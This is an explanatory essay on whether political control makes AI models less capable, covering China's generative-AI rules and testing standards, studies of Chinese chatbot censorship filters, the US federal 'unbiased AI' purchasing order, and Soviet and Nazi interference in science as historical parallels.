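# Can regimes get AI that is both highly capable and politically obedient?

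## What is the supposed tradeoff between capable AI and obedient AI?

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a vast collection of text and uses them to write new text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. Governments that control political speech want them for the same reasons as other governments, chiefly economic growth and military strength, but also want them to stay within political limits. Many observers believe these goals conflict, because making a model politically obedient will also make it less capable. Most of the evidence comes from China, which has both strict rules on what AI may write and models close to the world's best. Governments and owners in democracies also put political pressure on AI, and the same tests apply to them.

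### The predictions of 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, China's large technology companies hurried to build rivals. Most outside commentators were pessimistic about their chances. In March 2023, Foreign Policy's *China’s Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say* predicted that censorship could "dramatically hinder" Chinese language models and leave the country a step behind the West. Xu Liang, the Chinese developer of a chatbot called ChatYuan, said that even if the search company Baidu launched its Ernie Bot on time, the authorities would probably soon suspend it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Between Technological Competition and Information Censorship*. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, thought Chinese models in general were unlikely to approach ChatGPT's level, a forecast that ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption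 of Chinese AI* later revisited.

Part of the case for a tradeoff was that a chatbot's answers are hard to censor precisely. Chinese censors had long worked by keyword, but a language model composes each answer afresh, so no list of forbidden words can anticipate everything it might produce. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) argued that the available methods for keeping a model off a topic work "more like sledgehammers than scalpels". A developer who wants to be sure of avoiding a subject will also block many harmless answers, and China's penalties for slips push companies toward caution. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models may not even count to ten, since eight and nine together suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Toner, Xiao and Ding judged that China trailed by "years, not months".

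The other part concerned training data. Draft rules from April 2023 required developers to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of the data they used. Helen Toner, commenting in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, thought Chinese groups would most likely struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep pace. The economist Stephen Roach made the strongest version of this argument in *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy*, claiming that large models depend on information, so censorship leaves China with small ones. He cited the survey organisation Freedom House, which gave China 2 points out of 35 for freedom of online content in 2022, against an average of 20. However, that score measures what people in China can read and publish, not what a company can collect for training. James Wang, a technology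 investor, told ChinaFile that developers in both countries use largely the same data.

Replies came almost at once. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden, told DigiChina that Chinese services would develop around specific tasks, since people seldom ask a car or a toaster about politics. Ding, in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), expected regulators to soften the draft rules, which they did in July, and companies to turn towards business customers, although he was also one of the three who had judged China to be years behind. Marianne Lu later made the fullest rebuttal in *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown*, arguing that censorship constrains public-facing chatbots and hardly anything else. For example, a Huawei model for coal mines watches camera signals for faults and produces no political content to censor. She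 thought shortages of chips and leading researchers would hold China back more.

Chinese models have since come within months of the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put their average lag behind the best American models at seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in November 2026 of a lag of up to nine months.

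So the strong prediction failed. The rebuttal was not quite right either, because the models that closed the gap were mostly general-purpose ones, the kind that run chatbots, and they were subject to censorship. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is an example. Lu came nearest with her closing remark that Chinese companies would find ways to satisfy the party and still produce good output. None of this settles whether political control makes models less capable, since a model could come close to the leading ones and still be held back by it. Measuring that effect requires knowing where the control is applied.

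### How a language model is made

A model is a network of simple processing units, and its "weights" are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. Training algorithms adjust the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over an enormous number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that nobody writes the model's abilities by hand.

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of that text and picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of political opinion. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, reasons and refuses. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge sample answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The same report finds that recent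 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Finally, the developer deploys the model, either inside an online service or as an open-weight model, whose weights others can download and run.

Developers and companies can exert political control at each of these points. A developer can delete unwelcome text before pretraining, or use post-training to make the model avoid or take particular positions, a practice called political tuning. A company can also add a service filter, which is separate software that blocks or deletes questions and answers. Deleting training text and political tuning both change the model's weights, so they could change what it can do. A service filter does not change the weights, and users who download an open-weight model do not get the filter with it.

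Yu's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* used this difference in an early test of four Chinese models in 2024. She put the same political questions to the versions on Hugging Face, an international site for sharing models, and, for three of the four, to the versions on officially approved Chinese sites. The less restricted versions gave fuller answers to politically sensitive questions. One approved version, asked about the rule of law, gave a garbled reply that mentioned "the rule of Frosty" and, in Chinese, a tomato trade. On questions that did not trigger censorship, the leading Chinese models came close to ChatGPT. The test was small, Yu judged the answers by eye, and she could not separate the filter's effects from those of any differences between the models on the two sites. Still, the results were the first hint that censorship might make answers much worse on one subject while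 any harm on another was hard to detect.

### Capability and obedience

Capability here means how well a model performs tasks such as mathematics, coding, research and factual recall. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that benchmarks often overstate how useful a system is in practice. It also calls the abilities of current systems "jagged", meaning that a model can pass a very hard test and fail an easy task, so a single overall score can hide this unevenness.

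Political obedience is how closely a model keeps to the political limits and positions that a government or owner demands. Chinese developers try to make their models both capable and obedient. Ito and Takaguchi (2024), in *中国における大規模言語モデルの革新と検閲* ("Innovation and censorship in Chinese large language models"), found signs that Chinese developers want their models to avoid sensitive questions as well as score higher on benchmarks, while developers elsewhere aim for higher scores.

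Obedience covers several behaviours that do not have to occur together. The simplest is silence, where a model declines or evades a question. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of evasion in which a model is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and replies that schools serve children between 5 and 18. Another behaviour is repeating an official line, where the model answers but gives the government's position or leaves out key facts. According to ChinaFile, when testers asked DeepSeek's model about Taiwan, it wrongly claimed that the United States had acknowledged Beijing's sovereignty over the island. This is worse for the user than silence, because a refusal at least shows that something is missing.

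Loyalty in carrying out tasks differs from both silence and repetition. A government that uses AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, will want them to serve its purposes in situations that nobody writing the rules foresaw. A model that declines every question about Tiananmen may still help an activist translate a leaflet that never mentions the subject, or help an official hide a failure from his superiors. Loyalty of this sort needs political judgement, while silence needs little more than a list of topics, and there is no reason to expect the two to reduce a model's capability equally. Most published tests measure silence or repetition.

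### Three routes to a cost

Political control could most directly weaken a model through its data and training. If censorship removes enough text before pretraining, the model has less to learn from. The Decoder's *China's race to dominate AI may be hindered by its censorship agenda* observed that a training dataset approved by the Chinese government was far too small to produce a capable model by itself, which would matter a great deal if developers had to use nothing else. Political tuning could also do harm beyond its target. Yaqiu Wang, a researcher on free expression at the University of Chicago, told ChinaFile that censorship shapes what a model learns from, so falsehoods can spread into subjects with no political content. However, Toner allowed in the DigiChina forum that strict data rules might give Chinese teams an advantage by pushing them to build better filtering tools.

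Control can also affect the people who build the models. A government that punishes entrepreneurs and scientists may drive them abroad or make those who stay timid. *Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT* (Yuan, 2023) said that China had once seemed about to challenge American dominance in AI but had since become a very different place for innovation. Toner, Xiao and Ding reported that many Chinese start-ups were moving their operations abroad, partly to escape regulation and partly to reach foreign investors. After DeepSeek's success, however, Wang, the investor, noticed that more Chinese entrepreneurs wanted to build at home. Comparing two versions of one model would not reveal these effects, since the same staff would have built both.

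The third route concerns what the ruler can learn. Fear of punishment keeps people from writing what they think and officials from reporting bad news. ChinaFile notes that censorship makes Chinese social media an unreliable gauge of public opinion. An AI system may summarise such material very well for a government and still mislead it, because the truth is missing from the material. The model can score as well as any other on mathematics or coding, but the decisions the ruler makes with it suffer.

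### How to measure the cost

The capability cost of a political restriction is the difference in measured ability between a model without the restriction and an otherwise identical model with it:

C = A(unrestricted) − A(restricted)

A is the score on a given kind of task. The two models must have the same computing power, data budget and staff. Data budget means the resources for gathering and preparing text, not the amount of text left after censorship, because holding that amount equal would hide one of the harms the comparison is meant to detect. C is positive if the restriction lowers ability and negative if it raises it.

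C needs a separate value for each kind of task. Suppose an unrestricted model scores 80 per cent in mathematics and 70 per cent in modern Chinese history, and an otherwise identical restricted model scores 79 and 40. C is then 1 point in mathematics and 30 points in history. On a benchmark with 95 mathematics questions and 5 history questions, the overall difference would be about 2.5 points, which overstates the loss in mathematics and understates the loss in history.

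Research on safety training offers the nearest published parallel. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines a "safety tax" as the fall in a model's reasoning score after safety training. This is C with safety rules instead of political ones. *Safety Tax* (2025) reported such falls in models trained for step-by-step reasoning, and their size depended on the training material. A set of safety examples called DirectRefusal made the models safer than a set called SafeChain did, but it also reduced their reasoning accuracy more. With SafeChain, one of the models lost only about 1 per cent. The paper concluded that the tradeoff seemed unavoidable with its method of training, whereas the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and not assuming a loss. That advice is the better guide for political tuning as well. Before-and-after tests are also fairly cheap, because they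 need only one model. To measure the effect of censored pretraining data, a developer would have to train two models from the beginning, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Comparing the best Chinese model with the best American one does not measure C, because the models differ in much more than censorship. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who describe American companies as relying on plentiful Nvidia chips and Chinese ones as working with leaner methods. Ahmed's headline attributes China's difficulties to export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ding had already pointed in 2023 to commercial targets that left Chinese laboratories less free to experiment. Any of these could produce a gap even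 without censorship. A narrow gap could also hide a real loss of capability from censorship if cheap engineering talent or borrowed research made up for it.

The word "unrestricted" is also a problem because American models have restrictions and leanings of their own, so a comparison between countries has no unrestricted model as a baseline. Fisher and colleagues argue that a perfectly neutral model cannot exist, because a moderate answer is still a political position and silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. The training text and the people who rate answers also introduce biases. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) collected 208,152 ratings of AI answers from 7,434 participants and found that the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama lean liberal, while those of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, do not.

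Wang, the free-expression researcher, rejects the comparison between American and Chinese restrictions as a false equivalence, because in China the state imposes the limits and nobody can appeal. That is a strong point about legitimacy, but it does not affect the calculation, because a model's score does not depend on who ordered the training or why. "Unrestricted" in the formula can therefore only mean "without the particular restriction under test". For a ban on discussing Tiananmen, C measures how much that ban lowers the model's score, whatever the model's other leanings.

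## What do governments require of AI models, and how do developers comply?

The restrictions on Chinese chatbots come mainly from the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. The American federal government has taken a narrower approach since July 2025, attaching political conditions to the AI that its own agencies buy.

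### China's Interim Measures

Article 4 of the Measures requires providers to uphold the Core Socialist Values, an official list of twelve virtues that includes patriotism and harmony. It bans content that many other countries also restrict, such as the promotion of terrorism. It also bans incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, material that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, and "fake and harmful information". The Measures do not define these phrases. The same article calls for more accurate and reliable output, but an accurate account of a famine or a massacre could harm a nation's image.

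Under Article 17, a service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment, and its provider must file its algorithms with the authorities. The rule applies to services with this kind of influence, not to models as such, but a general-purpose chatbot plainly qualifies. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the rule more broadly, as government approval of every Chinese model before release. They cite a count by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, of 238 services that completed the filing in 2024.

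Article 2 limits these requirements to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there are exempt. The Measures probably don't cover Huawei's model for coal mines or an uncensored model that a laboratory keeps for its own research. They also don't prevent a Chinese developer from building both of the models needed for the capability-cost formula and comparing them in private.

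Article 7 requires a company only to take "effective measures" to improve its training data, so it can comply by making a reasonable effort. The draft had required the data to be accurate and objective, a standard nobody could have met for a large part of the internet.

Article 21 refers most violations to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators may warn or criticise the provider or order a correction. They may suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Criminal cases go to prosecutors. For services based abroad, Article 20 lets the regulator call for "technical measures", which in practice means blocking.

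### The security standard

The Measures contain no numerical tests. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, introduced these in February 2024. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) set out what a provider should check before filing. If a company tested itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality had to sign the report. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, built on that document and has been in force since 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended, not compulsory, as the prefix GB/T indicates, but it exists to support filing and official testing, so a provider who ignored it would probably struggle to launch. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek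 all helped to draft it.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight largely repeat the bans in Article 4, nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as copyright, privacy and unreliable medical information.

Before collecting text from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the developer must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, the developer checks the text again, then uses keyword lists, classification models and human spot checks to remove banned items from what remains. Because the limit applies to the whole source, a foreign newspaper with occasional articles on forbidden subjects could pass and lose only those articles, while a site devoted to human rights in China would be excluded entirely. A companion standard covers training data in more detail. Its draft treated criticism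 of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China as safety problems, according to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Rules like these would remove much of what a model could learn about a few subjects but very little of what it needs for mathematics or programming.

The 2025 standard also loosens two of its predecessor's rules. TC260 had forbidden training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, which, read strictly, could have excluded much of the foreign internet, including Wikipedia. The national standard drops that ban, and it no longer requires companies that build on another company's model to choose one that has been through filing. Other laws may still restrict both practices, but dropping the training ban eases the data shortage that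 pessimists in 2023 expected to hold China back.

To test refusals, the provider builds two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model must refuse, across the political and discrimination risks. The second contains questions it must answer, on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as health and occupations. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the first sample and no more than 5 per cent of the second. TC260 set the same thresholds in 2024, and the 2025 standard gives them in an appendix of reference methods.

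The 5 per cent ceiling is an attempt to keep chatbots useful. A model that refused anything near a forbidden subject, as Toner, Xiao and Ding expected, would pass the first test but fail the second, since many of the questions it must answer are close to sensitive subjects. However, companies write their own question banks and can choose easy questions. The ceiling also limits only refusals, not dishonest answers. Elsewhere the standard calls for answers that agree with "mainstream perception", so a developer can satisfy both tests by teaching the model the official account of a subject. The ceiling may therefore lead developers to replace some refusals with answers that follow the official line.

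Developers also cannot meet the standard with a service filter alone. A third bank holds at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers that testers sample must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's direct output, before other software processes it. Developers therefore have to shape the model itself, through its data or political tuning, and anyone who later downloads the weights is likely to get some of the restrictions with them.

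### Enforcement

Officials also check models themselves rather than relying only on companies' reports. Pan and Xu cite the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, on specialised CAC teams that audited models and concentrated on politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025, the CAC also ran a campaign against the abuse of AI technology. The regulator said that the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages, and that two other companies, 360 and DeepInsight Technology, improved their software's recognition of political and pornographic material. This account is official publicity, so it is better evidence of what the CAC wanted than of how well the changes worked.

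These cases ended in corrections, but the authorities reportedly ordered two smaller AI sites to close for failing to meet the legal requirements, according to *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues. The American translators of the State Administration for Market Regulation standard thought it unclear how far officials could enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

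Some evidence suggests that the rules changed how models behave. In Pan and Xu's comparison, ChatGLM, a Chinese model from before the Measures took effect, refused political questions much less often than the later Chinese models. A single early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu warn that their study cannot show that regulation caused the refusals.

### How a question passes through a Chinese chatbot

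Suppose a user asks a model in Chinese what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Censorship began affecting the answer long before the model was trained. Pan and Xu point out that decades of deletions have left large gaps in Chinese text online, particularly about protests. The developer then applies the 5 per cent limit and filters the remaining text. Some accounts of 1989 will survive, especially in English, because the training data is too large for anyone to find every unwelcome passage.

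Developers use post-training to deal with what the model has learned anyway. The standard suggests that they keep a bank of risky questions, use it to adjust the model, and then retest it. They can also fine-tune the model by training it further on examples that annotators have labelled for safety. Annotators must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws, and a second person must approve every safety example. The model may learn to decline the Tiananmen question or to answer it in approved terms. After launch, Article 14 requires a provider who discovers illegal output to correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities.

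Training does not prevent every prohibited answer, so companies add filters. Ablove and colleagues studied the filters of five Chinese services in March 2025. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they compiled 80 potentially sensitive questions, translated each into English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and asked each service every version five times. They recorded the data passing between the service and the browser and compared it with what appeared on the screen, which let them distinguish blocks by a filter from refusals by the model.

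In four of the five services, an input filter blocked the Tiananmen question before the model wrote anything, whether the question was in simplified or traditional characters. These filters blocked the same questions on all five attempts. DeepSeek's gave no warning that a filter had acted, so a tester who read only the screen could easily have mistaken the block for the model's own refusal. Any test that uses a company's chat page has this problem, including Yu's tests of approved Chinese sites.

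If a question passes the input filter, the service may search the web. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat sometimes blocked a question after the results had arrived but before the answer began. Of the questions that passed the input filter, DeepSeek answered 88 per cent when it did not search and 22 per cent when it did. Search results may have brought in material that set off the filters, and DeepSeek often blocked answers when the results included sites inaccessible in mainland China, such as Wikipedia and the New York Times. But the service determines when to search, and it may do so more often for contentious questions. Baidu-Chat, by contrast, answered far more often after a completed search.

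The last filter checks the answer as the model writes it. When the researchers asked Qwen who the leader of China is, the model wrote that Xi Jinping is president and mentioned his position in the Communist Party. The filter then replaced the answer with a warning about possibly inappropriate content. Output filters were erratic because a model words its answer differently each time. In 349 cases, a service's output filter blocked a question at least once, but it blocked all five attempts in only 29 of them. DeepSeek and Qwen had typically written nearly the whole answer before the filter intervened. Since the model could produce the answer, the filter made the service less useful without making the model less capable.

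The five companies work under the same rules but blocked very different numbers of questions:

| Service (company) | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Stage with the most blocks | Share of the service's blocks at that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 186 | Output | 79% |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 117 | Output | 53% |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 88 | Output | 62% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 62 | Input | 74% |
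| Doubao (ByteDance) | 14 | Input | 89% |

Doubao's count may be low because its model learned in post-training to avoid sensitive content, leaving less for the filter to block. Ablove and colleagues did not count refusals or evasions by the models themselves, so the low count does not show that Doubao is the freest of the five.

The researchers found similar input blocking when testing from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The Measures cover services for the mainland public, so a company could in principle relax its filters for everyone else. Companies may use the same filters everywhere because it is simpler, or because they fear that an embarrassing answer abroad will cause trouble at home.

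### The American purchasing order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them not to slant answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers to deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

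The order rests on the claim that building ideology into a model can make its output less accurate. It supports this with three anecdotes, including one about a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, but cites no measurements.

The order asks for neutrality, but naming a single ideology as the example makes it a form of political pressure. The documents that implement it are more even-handed in their wording. The White House budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". The Department of Energy's document of the same title (2026) includes a contract clause under which an AI system may not, by default, systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint.

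Neither document sets a pass mark like China's 95 per cent. Under Vought's guidance, agencies mainly request paperwork from vendors, such as a usage policy, a description of the model and its test results, and a way for users to report bad answers. They can also request the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, results from tests that use matching questions about opposing political sides, and details of any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. The seller of a Chinese model would have to describe many such changes. The order lets vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the judgements they have built into their models, so some may need to change their documents more than their models, which would not make the models less capable.

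The penalties are commercial. Under the Department of Energy clause, a contractor in breach receives a notice and time to fix the problem. If the contractor does not fix it, the department can withhold payment, suspend some of the system's functions, record the failure for future bids or end the contract. The executive order adds that a vendor whose contract ends this way must pay for removing the system. The clause does not define how much bias counts as a material failure, and the department decides. Since most of the large American models in Stray's study lean liberal by default, an official looking for a breach could probably find one. For now, the department has exempted the contracts under which outside organisations run its national laboratories, because the policy is hard to apply to research. China's Article 2 makes a similar but broader exception.

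Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, but the details were still changing later that year. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a contract clause in March and revised it in June after industry objected. The revision gives vendors written notice and a chance to correct a fault before termination for cause, and caps what they pay for removing a system, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It is stricter about bias, requiring contractors to ensure compliance rather than only make commercial efforts to do so, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. In October the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on the two principles, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance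 on AI procurements* (2026). National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. His guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The Chinese rules have much greater legal force and scope than the American ones. They bind anyone who offers a chatbot to the mainland public, and the authorities can shut the service down. The American rules bind companies that choose to sell to federal agencies, and the main risk is losing the contract and paying to remove the system. An American developer that objects can turn down the business, or give the government a separately configured version and leave its main model unchanged. A Chinese company with a public chatbot can do neither, and because the standard tests unfiltered output, the company is under pressure to alter the model itself. Any loss of capability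 is therefore more likely to appear in Chinese models than in American ones.

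## What happened to sciences placed under political doctrine?

Several twentieth-century governments told scientists which theories to accept. Chinese regulators do not do this to AI developers, though they restrict what a model may write. The Soviet Union offers the most evidence, because it had very advanced science, strict political control and little contact with other countries. Kojevnikov (1999) reports in *Dialogues about knowledge and power in totalitarian political culture* that the historian Loren Graham thought it hard to imagine a better case for testing theories about science and society. Soviet leaders crippled genetics, but their attacks on physics, linguistics and computing did far less harm. The reasons for this difference help in judging what political control might do to AI.

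### Soviet genetics

Soviet genetics had an international reputation in the 1920s. Its best-known figure, Nikolai Vavilov, travelled to about 50 countries and built a seed collection that he hoped would help end hunger. When the British geneticist William Bateson visited in 1925, Vavilov had 400 research stations and around 20,000 workers, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*.

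Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, made his name with vernalisation, which meant chilling the seeds of winter wheat and sowing them in spring. Farmers normally sow winter wheat in autumn, and a hard frost can kill it. Lysenko claimed that his method would also raise yields greatly. Chilling makes some plants ripen sooner, which could help in a cold climate, but *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) points out that researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had already studied the method without seeing higher yields. Lysenko also believed that the treatment changed the plant's descendants, which geneticists knew to be false. From 1932 he and Isai Prezent, a Marxist ideologist, worked on a doctrine that denied the existence of genes and held that breeders could change heredity by "retraining" plants. They called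 it Michurinism, after a famous fruit breeder whose main ideas had nothing in common with theirs.

The leadership wanted quick results. Stalin had forced the peasants onto collective farms, and farming was in crisis. Geneticists offered new crop varieties in four or five years, and Lysenko in two or three. In 1929 several experts called vernalisation promising but advised testing it thoroughly first. The authorities ignored this advice and in 1931 ordered farms to adopt the technique. By 1935 it had proved far too laborious, and sometimes harmful because fewer seeds germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies, which appealed to Stalin. His theory of heredity did too, because Stalin already believed that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life.

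Lysenko rose while the state was killing his opponents. In 1937 he complained that the leaders of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences gave him too little support, and soon after, the authorities shot its president and two deputies. Twelve of the academy's 52 full members were shot between 1936 and 1938, and Lysenko became president. In 1939 he and Prezent denounced Vavilov to the prime minister. The police arrested Vavilov the next year, and he starved to death in prison in 1943. At his plant institute, at least ten leading researchers were shot or died in prison, twelve spent years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs. The dispute over heredity does not account for every death among biologists, because the purges reached scientists in all fields, and there are no exact figures for geneticists.

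Research and teaching in genetics nevertheless continued until 1948. After the war biologists sent the party's Central Committee many complaints about Lysenko, and in April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the party official who supervised science, joined his critics. Historians disagree about how close the geneticists came to winning. Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, thinks Lysenko had almost lost the first round when he appealed to Stalin over Zhdanov's head. Borinskaya and colleagues think he was certain to win. They have the better evidence, an October 1947 letter in which Stalin told Lysenko that Michurin's approach was the only scientific one and promised him the party's support. Another famine had just killed about 2 million people, and Lysenko was promising a branching wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800.

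Stalin personally reviewed the speech Lysenko gave to open a special session of the agricultural academy on 31 July 1948. About 700 people attended. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics, and they mostly asked for both schools to be allowed. One of them, Joseph Rapoport, correctly predicted that biologists would soon understand what genes are. In his closing statement, Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had examined and approved his report, which ended the argument. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four later. Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him.

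Later that August the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss anyone who had actively fought Michurinism. Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors. With demotions and removals from senior posts, the total reached several thousand, according to Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed a Soviet commission on the history of genetics. Three biologists killed themselves. Officials also destroyed textbooks and the mutant strains that geneticists used in experiments.

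The ban cut Soviet biologists off from genetics in the years when researchers abroad worked out the structure of DNA. It also lowered standards in neighbouring fields. In 1950 the Soviet academies celebrated Olga Lepeshinskaia, who claimed to have watched cells form from unstructured living matter. Some scientists kept doing good work but attributed it to the official doctrine. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, used genetic methods to breed a high-yield, rust-resistant wheat, then credited Michurinism for it at the 1948 session.

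Lysenko's effect on harvests is much harder to establish. He did not cause the famine of 1932–33, which killed about 6 million people. Farms had only just begun to use vernalisation, and Borinskaya and colleagues attribute the hunger to collectivisation, grain seizures, drought and crop failures. The famine after the war struck a country that the fighting had devastated. Both famines helped Lysenko, because they left the leadership desperate for a miracle. He did damage harvests, because farms wasted labour and seed on his methods and breeders would otherwise have produced better varieties. These losses cannot be isolated in harvest totals, since the same farms also suffered from collectivisation, drought and war. Breeders like Luk'ianenko must also have limited the losses.

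Lysenko's power began to decline after Stalin died in 1953. Two years later, more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the party to end his control of biology. The signatories included the physicist Lev Landau and leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, whom the government could not easily ignore. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy, and physics institutes began to house genetics laboratories. But Lysenko won over Nikita Khrushchev with new promises about yields and stayed on as his adviser. Genetics returned fully to research and teaching only after the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964. Even then, Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, ran the agricultural academy until 1978.

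### How typical was genetics?

Kojevnikov argues in *Games of Stalinist Democracy* (2000) that critics of the Soviet Union made genetics the standard example because it best supported their case. The Soviet Communist Party boasted of five ideological successes in scholarship between 1947 and 1951, in philosophy, biology, linguistics, physiology and political economy. The four outside biology attracted little attention abroad because they did no obvious damage.

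In linguistics the outcome was the opposite of the one in biology. The closest equivalent of Michurinism was Nikolai Marr's revolutionary and anti-Western "new doctrine on language." In June 1950, after a debate in the party newspaper Pravda, Stalin rejected Marr's doctrine in favor of the traditional comparative method that linguists used everywhere else. Scholars also had dozens of smaller disputes in these years, many of which were really about jobs or personal grudges. Kojevnikov finds that many of the disputes had no effect on research.

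Kojevnikov's count of disputes is a useful correction for anyone who cites Lysenko as proof that doctrine ruins science. However, the count doesn't measure how much damage each dispute did. One of them wrecked a major science for most of two decades, so even a low chance of such a disaster would be a serious risk.

### German physics

From about 1920, well before the Nazis took power, the Nobel laureates Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark campaigned for a "German physics" and attacked Einstein's theory of relativity. They wanted physics to rest on mechanical causes that people could picture, and trusted experiment over theory. According to *Between Pacifism and Nuclear Energy (1930-1955)* (2007), they called Einstein's work absurd and spiritually dangerous, said it lacked conclusive evidence, and claimed that classical physics could give the same results. Lenard began with physical arguments,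 which Einstein tried to answer, then turned to nationalist and antisemitic ones. *General relativity and the growth of a sub-discipline "gravitation"* (2016) notes that the critics never persuaded most of the physicists working on relativity, though they may have discouraged young people from entering the field.

Lenard and Stark had declared their support for Hitler in 1924. When he came to power in 1933, the government dismissed Jewish scientists from the universities, whatever their theories. Stark then turned on non-Jewish colleagues who taught modern physics. In July 1937 the SS weekly, *Das Schwarze Korps*, carried a full-page attack on "white Jews" in science. Its main target was Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. Heisenberg asked Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, either to endorse the attack, in which case he would resign, or to restore his honour. Himmler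 cleared him a year later, according to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*. Stark's allies still had a partial victory, because the Munich chair that Heisenberg had hoped for went to a mediocre applied physicist.

Himmler reportedly let Heisenberg teach modern physics as long as he did not mention Jewish authors. Even this condition seems to have had little effect. Gottstein, in *Comment on "Heisenberg in Poland" by Jeremy Bernstein*, reports that his 1944 copy of Heisenberg's book on quantum theory mentions Einstein five times and Max Born four times.

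The movement lost official support mainly because it had nothing to offer a country at war. Ludwig Prandtl, Germany's leading expert on aerodynamics, defended Heisenberg, and industrial physicists warned that the country was training too few theorists. At a meeting in Munich in November 1940, Lenard's and Stark's followers conceded that relativity and quantum mechanics belonged to physics.

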